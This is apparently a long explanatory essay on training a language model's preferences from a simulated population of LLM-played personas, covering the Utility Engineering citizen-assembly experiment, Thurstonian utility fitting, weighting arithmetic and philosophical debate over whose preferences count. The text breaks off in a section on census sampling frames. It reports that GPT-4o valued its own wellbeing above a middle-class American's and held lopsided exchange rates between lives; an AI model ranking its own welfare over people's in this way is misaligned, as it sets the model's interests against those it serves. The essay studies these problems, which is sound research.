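# Choosing and weighting the simulated populations that set a language model's values

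## How can a simulated population set what a language model prefers?

When researchers ask a capable large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, which of two outcomes it prefers, and repeat this for thousands of pairs, its answers mostly fit a single order from worst to best. Further training can change that order, and one proposal is to base the new order on a simulated population. A second model receives profiles of many different fictional people and answers each question in the role of each person. Researchers count the answers and train the first model to reproduce the count. They also choose which people to simulate and how much weight to give each one.

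In this work, a model prefers outcome x to outcome y if it picks x more often than y when it has to pick one. This definition leaves open whether the model feels or wants anything.

A *persona* is a profile of a person (age, sex, region and so on). Researchers give it to a language model and ask the model to respond "as" that type of person (*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, 2026). A model answering one question as one persona is a *simulated respondent*. *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agent* (2026) credits the idea's use in public-opinion research to Argyle and colleagues, who in 2023 gave models the demographic backstories of real survey respondents and tested whether the resulting "silicon samples" reproduced human response patterns.

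*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, February 2025) used the preferences of simulated respondents as a training target, though most of the paper concerns measurement. In the ranking it measured for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, one life in Japan was worth about ten in the United States, and the model's own wellbeing was worth more than that of a middle-class American. The paper proposed replacing such rankings with those of a simulated citizen assembly. A real citizen assembly is a group of randomly selected citizens who deliberate on a contested question. The revised version, presented later that year at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, has the same assembly and results and adds a public link to code and data.

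### From forced choices to a ranking

In each of the method's questions, the model reads two short descriptions of the world, labelled A and B, and must answer with only the letter of the one it would prefer. The outcomes described range from trivial to catastrophic, and include a kayak for the model, a 10% fall in global poverty, citizenship in Japan for a selection of AIs, and an asteroid impact.

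Asking about each pair of outcomes only once would mislead, because models vary their answers and some lean towards one letter. GPT-4o picked A when choosing between 3,000 dollars and a car, whichever option was labelled A, but it chose by content between 10,000 dollars and 1,000 dollars. Mazeika and colleagues interpret always picking A as indifference, and they ask each question ten times in each order. The *preference share* is the proportion of these twenty answers that favour one outcome over the other, so it is one half when the model always picks A.

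Shares for thousands of separate pairs do not yet make a ranking. To get one, the researchers fit a model of choice that *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), a study that applies the method to educational questions, traces to Thurstone's law of comparative judgment of 1927. The Thurstonian model treats the value of a thing to a chooser as something that wobbles. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how much the chooser values it, and on every occasion the chooser draws that number afresh from a bell curve. The outcome with the higher draw wins. If the draws are independent, the probability of choosing x over y is

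$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$ are the average utilities of the two outcomes, and the variances $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$ measure how widely each utility varies from draw to draw. $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve, which converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability, so $\Phi(0)$ is 0.5 and $\Phi(1)$ is about 0.84. If x has mean 1, y has mean 0, and each has variance 0.5, the denominator is 1 and x should be preferred 84% of the time. If each variance is 2 instead, the denominator doubles and x should be preferred only 69% of the time. Only the gap between the means relative to the spread matters, so the zero point and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary.

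Fitting adjusts the means and variances to bring the predicted probabilities as close as possible to the observed shares. For 500 outcomes, there are 500 means and 500 variances, which Mazeika and colleagues estimated from 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs. They chose the pairs as they went along, favouring those whose outcomes had similar utilities and few comparisons so far.

The fit could have failed, because answers that run in circles (x over y, y over z, z over x) match no ranking. When Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to random answers, those utilities predicted new choices 50.3% of the time, no better than chance. Utilities fitted to GPT-4o's answers predicted 92.0% of its choices on pairs left out of the fit.

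The same arithmetic applies to a population, but the share is now the fraction of people who chose x, and the variances reflect disagreement between people as well as inconsistency within each person. The *target utility* is the numerical ranking that fits these shares and that the trained model should adopt. It misses how strongly people hold their preferences, because a forced choice records only which option each person picked. If half the population strongly prefers x and the other half mildly prefers y, the share is one half, just as it would be if nobody cared.

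### Six citizens and a vote

Mazeika and colleagues began with 373 outcomes and drew 12,746 questions from the 69,378 possible pairs. For each question, they drew six new profiles from the 2023 American Community Survey, a yearly survey for which the US Census Bureau publishes individual records. Each profile contained age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, household income, marital status and state of residence. The researchers then assigned each profile a party, Democrat or Republican, with equal probability.

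Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct played the citizens. It received each citizen's profile and instructions to have "personal biases and beliefs consistent with your profile", down to accent and choice of words. The instructions differed by party, with "do not assume far left ideologies" for a Democrat and "do not assume moderate ideologies" for a Republican. Each citizen then cast one vote. The written procedure has no stage at which the six hear one another, so in that respect it is closer to an opinion poll than to a real citizens' assembly, where deliberation is much of the purpose.

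The votes on question $q$ became a share by simple division:

$$\hat{p}(o_1 \succ o_2 \mid q) = \frac{\text{number of votes for } o_1}{K}$$

where $o_1$ and $o_2$ are the two outcomes and $K$ is the number of citizens, here six. Four votes for $o_1$ make a share of 0.67. Across all the questions the method used 76,476 simulated votes, but the share for any single question could take only seven values, from 0 to 1 in steps of a sixth, which makes it a noisy figure.

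The model that learned from these shares was a smaller relative, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 8 billion parameters. For each question it produces a probability for the answer "A" and another for "B". Mazeika and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on examples with known targets, to reduce the cross-entropy between the model's probabilities and the assembly's shares:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{utility}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[-p \log P_\theta(o_1 \mid q) - (1-p)\log P_\theta(o_2 \mid q)\right]$$

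In this expression $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters of the model, $p$ for the assembly's share in favour of $o_1$, $P_\theta$ for the probability that the model gives to an answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the training questions. Suppose four citizens out of six chose $o_1$ on a question. The loss is 0.69 if the model gives $o_1$ a probability of 0.5, falls to its minimum of 0.64 at two thirds, and rises to 1.54 at 0.99, so it penalises near-certainty more than indifference. The model therefore learns how the assembly divided as well as which side won. Training only on the majority's choice would have pushed every probability towards 0 or 1.

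This loss does not contain $\mu$. The model trains on the shares and learns a ranking only to the extent that the shares imply one, so anything that changes the shares also changes the target utility.

Training on thousands of A-or-B questions could damage a model's other abilities, so the researchers added a second term to the loss. They ran the original model and the model in training on a general set of instructions and answers, and penalised the squared distance between their internal states at each layer. They also froze the final layer, which converts internal states into words. They trained the model on 10,196 questions, 80% of the total, in two passes and kept the other 2,550 for testing.

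### What the training changed

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct agreed with the majority of the assembly on 73.2% of the test questions before training and 90.6% afterwards. This net gain of about 440 questions removed roughly two thirds of the earlier disagreement.

The 90.6% measures how well a small model learned to copy an assembly in which a larger model simulated American citizens. No real citizens voted on these questions, so the figure would have been much the same even if real Americans disagreed with the larger model on every one. In the revised version, Mazeika and colleagues list the use of models as stand-ins for people among their limitations and describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

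The test is also easier than it may look, because the researchers split the data by question rather than by outcome. Each outcome appears in about 68 questions on average, about 55 of them in the training set, so the model had already seen practically every test outcome in other pairings. Doing well on the test is therefore good evidence that the model learned a ranking, but much weaker evidence that it would extend the assembly's values to new outcomes.

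Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether the retrained model still acts on its ranking. They asked open questions, such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum it would save from a fire, and counted how often it named the option with the highest value under its own fitted utilities. This rate of utility maximization fell by nearly a fifth, from 36.6% before training to 30.0% after it, though the researchers call it "mostly preserved". The rate was already low before training.

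The researchers' evidence on political bias is a plot. They fitted utilities over 150 US policy proposals for several models, and for politicians impersonated by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and plotted them all using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which sets of numbers differ most. The main direction separated left from right, and the existing models sat in a tight cluster, which the researchers connect with earlier reports of a left lean. After training, the small Llama model had moved away from the cluster. The researchers describe its bias as visibly reduced but don't quantify the reduction. The cause is also unclear, because the even split between the parties and the instruction about moderate Republicans would both tend to move a model along a left-right axis, whatever the census profiles contributed. The paper contains no measurement of the retrained model's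 exchange rates between lives, although lopsided rates were among the reasons for intervening.

Several studies from 2026 reuse the elicitation and the Thurstonian fit on newer models, and their results give some reason to doubt that a new ranking matters much for behaviour outside the questionnaire. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted rankings for seven models, and these predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 94.4%. They then asked the models to write essays and translations for a competition, and told them that if an entry won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, which was either high or low in that model's own ranking. Judges who could not see the promised outcome preferred the work done for the high-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Work done after a plain exhortation to work hard won 76.8%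 of its comparisons, so the models were able to write better and the judges were able to notice.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested five models, including both of the Llama models from the assembly experiment. They embedded the same pairwise choices in the task of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models still ranked categories of outcome in broadly the same order, but rankings within a category shifted a good deal, and exchange rates between outcomes changed by a median factor of 2.47. Mazeika and colleagues had found utilities stable under translation, typing errors, rewording and even a long software log placed before the question, but none of those changes alters what the model has to do with its answer. Stated preferences may also be unreliable. Most earlier studies had recorded them without consequences,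 so *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) required twenty models to carry out the tasks they chose.

None of these studies retrains a model on a simulated assembly. The assembly experiment gives good reason to think that a simulated population can set a model's answers to forced choices, but it is uncertain whether setting those answers also sets much else about the model.

### An unweighted count has weights too

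Mazeika and colleagues counted all six votes equally, which looks like a way of avoiding the question of weights. It is one answer to that question. Sort the respondents into *cells*, groups that combine demographic categories, such as rural women over 70. Let cell $g$ contain $n_g$ of the $K$ respondents, and let $x_g$ of those choose $o_1$. Then the simple count is

$$p = \frac{\sum_g x_g}{K} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{K}\cdot\frac{x_g}{n_g} = \sum_g w_g\, p_g$$

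The sums run over the cells that contain at least one respondent. $p_g$ is the preference share inside a cell, and $w_g$ is the cell's *weight*, the share of the total that it represents. The weights add up to one. Leaving the count unweighted is the same as setting each weight to the proportion of respondents who happened to come from that cell.

Suppose that four of the six citizens live in cities and two in the countryside. Three of the city dwellers choose $o_1$, and neither of the country dwellers does. The unweighted share is three out of six, or 0.5. If 80% of the population lives in cities, the weighted share is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.6. By the Thurstonian formula, the unweighted share ranks the two outcomes equally, so a model trained on it should be indifferent between them. The weighted share, from the same votes, puts $o_1$ ahead by about a quarter of a standard deviation of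 the difference in utilities, so a model trained on it should lean towards $o_1$.

The same holds when the respondents are real people. According to *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), whose values a system learns from human feedback depends on who the raters are and how their judgments are combined. In practice, the raters are often whoever was convenient to recruit, so some groups get too much weight even though nobody decided that they should.

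Drawing profiles at random from a census file is better because the weights then match the file on average, though they can be far off on a single question. Fifty states and two parties make a hundred cells, and six citizens can occupy at most six of them, so every other cell has a weight of zero for that question. Each citizen was equally likely to belong to either party, so about 400 of the 12,746 questions would be expected to go to six citizens from the same party. The researchers set these even odds by hand, giving each party a weight of one half and people who support neither a weight of zero.

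### Four decisions inside one formula

The weighted sum makes it possible to keep apart several decisions that a phrase like "a representative assembly" runs together.

One choice is the *constituency*, the set of beings whose preferences should count in the target. It determines which cells belong in the sum. The prompt that Mazeika and colleagues gave to each simulated citizen opens by describing "a person from the US", so residents of Lagos and people not yet born have a weight of zero. Researchers make this judgment about who matters before they look at any data, and no census could show whether it is right.

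The *sampling frame* is the list or dataset used to draw members of the constituency, such as a file of census records. It can fail to match the constituency. If someone whose preferences ought to count is missing from the frame, drawing a larger sample won't include them.

Researchers can leave the weights to chance, as in the assembly, or correct them afterwards against official population figures. The correction is made separately for each demographic cell, which makes fine cells attractive. However, *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* points out that finer categories describe a group more specifically but leave fewer human respondents to compare it with.

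The remaining factor is the persona's answer, which determines $p_g$. If Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct incorrectly predicts what rural women over 70 would choose, the error enters the target even with perfect weights, in proportion to that cell's share of the population. The wording of the prompt matters as much as the profile. Deleting the instruction about moderate Republicans might change the answers of half the assembly, on average, without changing any weights.

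## Whose preferences should count: one nation, all humans, or a wider group?

Mazeika and colleagues limited their simulated population to US residents, and anyone who builds another will also have to decide whom to include. Political philosophers have encountered the same problem with real electorates, and some doubt that any vote can solve it.

### Decisions that come before the count

*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) examines the proposal that an AI system should act on the combined ethical views of society. The proposal appeals to designers who think it unfair to impose their own values on everyone else, and to designers who would rather not think about ethics at all. Baum argues that it helps both groups less than they hope, because society has no single combined view. The result depends on whose views are included (standing), how they are measured, and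 how they are combined (aggregation).

A being has standing if its values enter the process, and the constituency is the set of beings with standing. Baum's example is a self-driving car that learns how fast to drive from its occupants. The occupants benefit from fast trips, but almost everyone else benefits from slower ones because they save energy. A study Baum cites found that energy efficiency per mile varied by 13% with the car's programming. Designers who let the car learn only from its occupants deny standing to everyone else, perhaps without realizing they have made that choice.

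Measurement is the procedure for finding out what each member values. An environmentalist who drives fast will give one result if the car records her driving and another if a questionnaire asks how she ought to drive. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies of how people discount the future. The estimated rates ran from −6%, at which later gains are worth more than present ones, to infinity, at which later gains are worth nothing. In the assembly experiment, a model in character had to make a forced choice, and another procedure might have found different values.

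Aggregating preferences can go wrong with as few as three voters, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785. Suppose one voter ranks three outcomes A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. A Thurstonian fit hides this cycle. With equal variances, the best-fitting average utilities are also equal, so the target utility shows indifference between each pair of outcomes, although the voters split two to one on every pair.

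Baum says designers cannot leave all these decisions to the system, because the way a process handles them depends on how somebody set it up. Democracies face the same issue of "who gets to vote on who gets to vote". Women in the United States and elsewhere first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

Baum concludes that the case for deferring to society is weak, and that designers could just as well defend an ethical view of their own choosing. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, cites Baum's argument but reaches a different conclusion. He agrees that social choice seems unable to settle whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. He adds that even before a vote on principles for AI, someone would have to decide whether to represent individuals or states. But he thinks that designers who build in a single moral doctrine impose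 it on people who reasonably reject it, and that with a powerful technology this could become a form of domination. He therefore looks for a procedure that people with different beliefs could accept as fair, though he expects no procedure to be perfect.

Baum shows that designers always impose some of their own views, but grants that social choice can reduce how much they impose. Outsiders can also dispute a stated constituency and published weights more easily than a complete ethical theory hidden in a model's training.

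### Why a group cannot vote on its own membership

Democratic theorists call the question of who belongs in the electorate the boundary problem. The topic is surprisingly new. In *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, Arrhenius quotes the political scientist Robert Dahl's 1970 complaint that the great philosophers of democracy had almost totally neglected it. Arrhenius credits Frederick Whelan with the pioneering paper, published in 1983.

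Suppose a club of 100 people votes on whether to admit 50 outsiders, all of whom want to join. The members oppose the change by 60 to 40. If only members vote, the outsiders stay out, but if the outsiders also vote, they get in by 90 to 60. Both votes follow majority rule, and the results differ only because different people took part. A preliminary vote on who may take part doesn't solve this, because somebody must first decide who may vote in that one, and so on without end.

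Some real political disputes are about who should get a vote. The Good Friday Agreement on Northern Ireland went to referendums in Northern Ireland and in the Republic of Ireland, while the British government represented the people of Great Britain. Arrhenius observes that an old-style Unionist would have preferred a vote of the whole United Kingdom, or of Northern Ireland alone, and that an Irish nationalist would have called those boundaries arbitrary. They could disagree about this even if both were committed to democracy.

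Whelan concluded that "democratic theory cannot itself provide any solution" to such disputes, and Dahl came to much the same view. Arrhenius disagrees, because he separates democracy as a method of making decisions from democracy as an ideal about the fair distribution of power. The method needs a list of voters before it can be used and was never expected to supply one, but the ideal can specify who should have power without a vote, just as a utilitarian would extend the franchise wherever doing so increased total wellbeing.

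I think this reply, like most such replies, stops the regress by moving the disagreement elsewhere, since people with different ideals will still draw different boundaries. But it does make clear that the choice of constituency must be supported by an argument, not another poll. Researchers could ask a simulated assembly of Americans whether foreigners should join it, and the assembly might say yes, but its answer would count only for someone who already accepted that Americans should decide.

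### Everyone affected, or everyone under the rules

The best-known argument rests on the all-affected principle, that people have a claim to influence any decision that affects them. Arrhenius illustrates its appeal with Barsebäck, a Swedish nuclear power station just across the water from Copenhagen. Sweden's elected representatives decided where to build it, and the Danes had hardly any say, although they would arguably have borne most of the burden of a serious accident.

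Taken literally, the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a vote on it is circular, because who is affected depends on which option wins, and that depends on who votes. In *Democratically Binding*, Goodin (2011) restates his 2007 solution, which is to include everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda. He accepts that this would give just about everyone in the world a vote on just about everything.

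This version readily applies to a language model deployed worldwide. The assembly's questions covered asteroid impacts and global poverty, and if a model's ranking of such outcomes influences behaviour at all, it could affect people who have never used the model. Under Goodin's principle, the preferences of all humans should therefore count, and probably those of a wider group.

He also argues that including too many people does no harm, because people with no stake in a question will vote at random and their votes will cancel out. That is roughly right for a majority vote, but it fails for preference shares. Suppose 40% of respondents have a stake in a question and 80% of them choose $o_1$, while the other 60% of respondents choose at random between the two outcomes. The share for $o_1$ is then 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.62. The same outcome wins, but the target falls from 0.80 to 0.62, and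 the Thurstonian gap between the outcomes shrinks from 0.84 standard deviations to 0.31. A model trained on the wider group would learn a much weaker preference for $o_1$.

The obvious fix is to give each person influence in proportion to their stake in the question, as the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey propose. Each cell's weight in the previous section's weighted sum would then vary by question, which can prevent the combined choices from forming a single ranking. Suppose only farmers have a stake in the choice between x and y, and they choose x; only fishers have a stake in y or z, and they choose y; and only miners have a stake in z or x, and they choose z. The combined choices form a cycle even if each person's preferences are consistent. A fixed electorate can also produce cycles, as Condorcet's voters do, but changing the electorate with the question adds another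 way for them to arise.

The definition of "affected" also matters. Arrhenius describes someone whose wellbeing suffers because they are disgusted by a neighbour's taste in books or bedroom activities. This person is affected, yet it seems wrong to give them any power over the neighbour's choices. Forced choices between states of the world invite this sort of preference because each respondent votes on outcomes for other people. Demographic weights cannot separate these nosy preferences from those based on a legitimate stake.

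Under the all-subjected principle, a rival that looks narrower, the people who must obey a set of rules should help to make them. A language model passes no laws, so this principle seems to give a worldwide model no constituency. The nearest equivalent would be the people who have to live with the model's refusals and judgments, such as its users, or job applicants whom an employer screens with it.

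However, Arrhenius doubts that the principle stays narrow even for ordinary laws. Sweden's seat-belt law binds him even if he never rides in a car, because he would be liable if he rode in one without a belt. Similarly, South Africa's laws bind everyone on Earth, since anyone who went there and broke them would be liable. By this reasoning, everyone is subject to a model's refusals, because anyone who used the model would encounter them. A definition that required actual enforcement would exclude most of these people, but it would need defending. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) suggest that the principle is best treated as a subset of the wider all-affected principle, and that it needs the wider principle to supplement it in any case.

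### One nation

Counting only one nation's preferences has advantages. A state has courts, elections and a legislature, so its residents can contest a decision about a model's values and hold somebody responsible for it. It also has official statistics on who they are. Gabriel finds some appeal in aligning a system with the principles of justice that its own society endorses, and notes that this already happens. For instance, American critics of algorithms that recommend parole judged them by the standards of fairness in American criminal justice.

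The strongest objection to counting only one nation's preferences is that a decision can also harm people outside its borders. Arrhenius imagines a US government that must test a nuclear weapon either in Nevada, where fallout would injure Americans, or near the border, where the wind would carry it into Mexico. It holds a referendum of US citizens, who choose the border by a large majority. If national territory determines who may vote, there is nothing undemocratic about this decision.

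Goodin also argues against treating existing communities as given. If democratic theory doesn't cover who belongs, it provides no grounds for extending the vote to women or the working class, and a community where one person in a thousand could vote would be no less democratic than one where every adult could.

A defender of national electorates could use Arrhenius's own distinction between ideals and methods to claim only that they may be a useful rule of thumb. Developers could then train a separate version of a model for each country. Gabriel gives three reasons to think this will not be enough. Some practices are oppressive even where most people support them, decent societies with different values still come into conflict, and AI may be hard to divide by country. The internet similarly kept common design principles and protocols despite many governments' attempts to localise it.

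The modest claim holds for a model that serves one country and has few effects outside it, but it does not justify training one model on American preferences and deploying it everywhere.

### A model's users

Users have a different sort of claim, because they receive the model's answers and depend on it for their own purposes, and a developer can observe what they ask for. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom*, use the term direct alignment for a system that pursues its operator's goals regardless of its effects on others. Counting users' preferences extends this idea from one operator to many. This approach plainly has some merit, since a tool that ignored its users would be a poor one.

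Korinek and Balwit contrast this with social alignment, which considers the welfare of everyone the system affects. In one of their examples, a developer builds a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network, discovers that it sharply increases political polarisation, and leaves it running. The system does what its operator wants but harms society. Economists call such harm to third parties an externality, and counting only users' preferences gives third parties no weight.

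If anyone can join the group, the weights also depend on who takes part. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the Twitter users who interacted with it, and a vocal minority taught it obscenities. Baum describes the rule as "vote early and often", and thinks that one vote per individual might have given better results. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) warns more generally that people could manipulate a society's combined values to bias the systems that learn from them. This would be fairly easy in a group that anyone can join by opening an account.

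Someone who favors using users' preferences can answer that governments should deal with externalities. Korinek and Balwit themselves look to social norms, laws and markets to restrain operators. With such restraints in place, users may well be the right group to consult on how long or formal an answer should be. But a target utility ranks outcomes such as a change in global poverty, in which the poor have far more at stake than the typical user.

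### All living humans

Two arguments for counting the preferences of all humans support each other. The first is that if people are free and equal, nobody should get more weight because of where they were born. The second, like Goodin's, is that everyone affected should have a say, and almost everybody has something at stake. Sampling all of humanity also spares the researcher from explaining why one country matters more than the rest.

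Goodin concedes that a global democracy may be politically impossible while sovereign states keep their own electorates, that language is a barrier, and that limited empathy between peoples might even make the attempt undesirable. Simulation removes part of the practical difficulty, since a researcher can write a persona for a Bolivian miner without holding a vote in Bolivia. Accountability is harder to provide, because a real miner has no court or parliament where he can object to the answer a model gave on his behalf. Researchers would also have to choose between weighting people equally and weighting countries equally.

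The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised the possibility in 2014 that "large segments of humanity have base or evil preferences", in which case counting more people's preferences could make the target worse. Excluding the worst people might help, but someone would have to define who they are. Baum cites Michel Foucault's history of madness to show how much ideas of who is unfit have changed, and thinks today's ideas are not necessarily correct either.

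A better reply is to count everyone's preferences but limit what those preferences can decide. Gabriel suggests that human rights could provide these limits, because people from African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions have defended them for their own reasons. Agreement is wider on rights against violence than on rights to goods such as health care, so these limits would leave most of the ranking to be determined by preference shares.

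For a model used worldwide, counting the preferences of all living people seems to me harder to argue against than counting those of any smaller group of them. The objections are more about how to do this than about who deserves to be included.

### Whose volition?

In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made one of the best-known proposals for aligning a very powerful AI, and it also draws on all of humanity. He suggested that the AI should follow humankind's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together. He wrote that the programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else".

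Yudkowsky's proposal differs from a simulated assembly in two ways that affect the count. A simulated citizen answers as a person with a given profile might answer today, biases included, whereas Yudkowsky wanted the answer the person would give after growing wiser. He also wanted strength of feeling to matter, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a slight, muddled one held by 60%, even though the 60% would win by preference share.

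Baum doubts that reflection reliably improves people's values. For example, the philosopher David Benatar's very careful reasoning led him to the view that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out, and this view looks worse than most people's unreflective opinion.

Extrapolation does not settle whose preferences should count either, because someone must still choose whose volition to extrapolate. Choosing "humankind" excludes every other animal, so animals' protection would depend entirely on how human reflection turned out. A defender can say that wiser humans would care about animals, and that their extrapolated preferences would protect them. The defender may be right, but people could once have used the same argument to tell women to rely on the considered goodwill of men.

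### Those who cannot answer for themselves

According to Baum, about a quarter of living humans are under 15, and democracies exclude them because children supposedly cannot make reasoned judgments. Baum suspects that excluding them does limited damage as long as parents have standing, since parents work hard for their children's success. It could still bias the result on questions that divide generations, such as acceptance of gay people.

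Another person can act as a proxy for someone who cannot vote. Goodin compares this to the guardianship of an underage heir, and requires a guardian to know enough to judge the heir's interests and to be willing to act on them when the guardian's own interests differ. Parents often meet both requirements. It is less clear that a language model playing a six-year-old meets the knowledge requirement, or that anyone could check whether it does.

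Future people are harder to include because they don't exist yet and can't be interviewed. Goodin calls them "ontologically disenfranchised". They could also outweigh everyone else. If future people outnumber the living by a hundred to one and each has a tenth of a living person's weight, they hold 91% of the total. Who belongs to the group may even depend on the decision. Baum gives the example of posthumans, people transformed by technology, who might come into existence only if the process gives them standing beforehand.

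For animals, the weight comes close to deciding the result. Let there be $N_h$ humans with a weight of 1 each and $N_c$ chickens with a weight of $w$ each. The chickens' share of the total weight is $s$, and the preference share is $p$:

$$s = \frac{wN_c}{N_h + wN_c}, \qquad p = (1-s)\,p_h + s\,p_c$$

Here $p_h$ is the share among humans and $p_c$ is the share a proxy reports for chickens. About 8.3 billion people are alive now, and farms hold about 27 billion chickens at any one time. Suppose the question is whether to end cages for hens or have cheaper eggs. Suppose also that 40% of humans choose to end cages, and that the proxy votes to end them on behalf of every chicken.

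| Weight per chicken | Chickens' share of total weight | Preference share for ending cages | Largest human majority that the chickens' votes can outweigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.40 | none |
| 0.01 | 3% | 0.42 | 51.6% |
| 0.1 | 25% | 0.55 | 66.3% |

The chickens have little effect on the result at a weight of 0.01 but reverse it at 0.1. The result changes at a weight of about 0.06, and no survey of humans or chickens could show whether the right weight is above or below that. The choice of population also matters, because counting every chicken that lives during a year, instead of those alive on one day, would more than double $N_c$. Chickens raised for meat live only weeks.

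The proxy also has an advantage because it casts the votes of all 27 billion chickens as a single bloc, possibly on instructions written by one designer, while humans disagree and partly cancel one another out. The instructions are easy enough to guess for questions about hens' cages. But chickens have no stake in most of the assembly's questions, such as whether the model should own a kayak. On those questions, the proxy must either abstain, which makes the constituency change with the question, or answer at random, which pulls every share towards one half.

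One argument for giving chickens' preferences a low weight is that humans are more cognitively sophisticated than chickens. Baum points out that, by the same argument, humans' preferences would count for less than those of posthumans or superintelligent machines, if either ever exists, so anyone who accepts the argument for chickens should be ready to accept it for humans too.

AI systems are the easiest members of a wider group to question. Researchers have already made models choose between options and used the answers to rank their preferences. But those choices reflect earlier training, so counting a model's preferences when choosing its own target values partly preserves whatever its developer trained into it before, and counts the developer's preferences a second time.

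Copying makes this worse, because if every copy counts, whoever can afford the most copies controls the total. Baum sees a dilemma between disenfranchising AI systems and disenfranchising everyone else. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy would avoid it by never building systems that merit standing. The legal scholar F. Patrick Hubbard holds that an AI with complex interaction skills, self-consciousness and the ability to pursue group benefits should have legal standing, and that refusing it would conflict with the egalitarian foundations of democratic society.

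Designers could cap a group's share of the total weight instead of weighting each member, much as the US Constitution gives each state two senators whatever its population. A 10% cap on future people would keep them from outweighing everyone else, however many of them there might be, but designers could not justify the 10% figure by counting people.

An alternative is to drop proxies. According to *Defining the demos*, democracy is about the agency of the people, so only agents can have a vote, and not every being with interests is an agent. The paper recommends focusing less on who makes a decision and more on what a group may permissibly do to others. On this approach, chickens would get no weight, but a rule against cruelty would bind the target whatever the respondents preferred. Someone would still have to choose the rule, but no one would have to guess at chickens' preferences.

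### What the respondents are there to do

Whether a constituency's proportions matter depends on why anyone consults its members. Annotators judge a language model's outputs so that developers can train it towards the answers the annotators prefer, most prominently through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026), a philosopher at the University of Toronto, distinguishes three roles that annotators might have, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

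Under the extension model, annotators stand in for designers who lack the time to judge every case. In 2022, OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences, and they screened annotators partly by agreement with those preferences. Demographic representation has no purpose here because the target is what the designers think. Annotators who resemble the designers are useful, and reweighting annotators to match a census would move the result away from that target.

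Under the evidence model, designers treat annotators' judgments as evidence for a claim, and the right mix of annotators depends on the claim. If designers want to know what a community finds offensive, they would naturally sample the community in proportion to its makeup, though a few unusually good judges of public opinion might do as well. If they want to know whether an output is actually harmful, including a wide range of people matters more than matching the population's proportions, because people in different situations notice different harms. A group that makes up 1% of the population may see a danger that the other 99% miss, in which case weighting its judgments at 1% would discard most of what it knows.

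Under the authority model, annotators' choices carry weight even if they are incorrect. Coyne compares the annotators to a "mini-legislature" whose decisions give developers a reason to act even when the developers disagree. Because the annotators are not elected, their claim to authority rests on random selection, representativeness and the developers' consent to be bound. A skewed sample is a more serious fault here than under the evidence model because it takes away the group's right to decide, and it is not clear that any statistical correction can restore it.

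Simulated respondents work better as evidence of what a population prefers than as representatives with the authority to decide for it. When they are used as evidence, census weights are meant to make the estimate more accurate, and researchers can test it against real people's answers. They are poor representatives because, even if a program draws a census record at random, the person it describes never hears the question, deliberates or agrees to represent anyone.

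Real people could supply some of the missing authority. Coyne discusses Collective Constitutional AI, in which an outside body chosen to be representative selects the principles and a language model applies them. Similarly, a randomly selected assembly of real people could decide whose preferences count and how to weight them, leaving only the individual questions to simulation. Someone would still have to decide who is eligible for the assembly, but its members could at least explain their decision and be held accountable for it.

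Without such a body, a developer who presents a simulated result as the public's decision risks what Coyne calls "responsibility laundering", appearing to hand responsibility to others while keeping control. In the assembly experiment, the researchers' choices of country, party odds and instructions fall under the extension model, even though the votes are attributed to citizens.

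## What does a census file include, and whom does it leave out?

After deciding whose preferences count, researchers still need a sampling frame, a source from which to draw those people. For a single nation, they usually choose between published census totals, individual census records, a population register and an existing set of personas. These frames cover different people and preserve different amounts of information about which traits occur together in the same person.

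### From published totals to personal records

Census totals are the easiest to obtain, but they mostly describe one variable at a time, such as the number of women, people over 65, or Ohio residents. If half the adults in a town are retired and half own their homes, retired homeowners could make up anywhere from none to half of the adults. A researcher who draws the two traits separately will make retired homeowners about a quarter of the simulated adults, regardless of their true share.

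Adding more traits produces implausible combinations. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, give the example of a person who earns $500,000 a year but can't afford health insurance. They argue that realistic people can't be reconstructed from census data that report traits separately. Some official tables do combine a few variables, so they started from the joint distribution of age, sex, race and state, and asked language models to write the rest of each profile.

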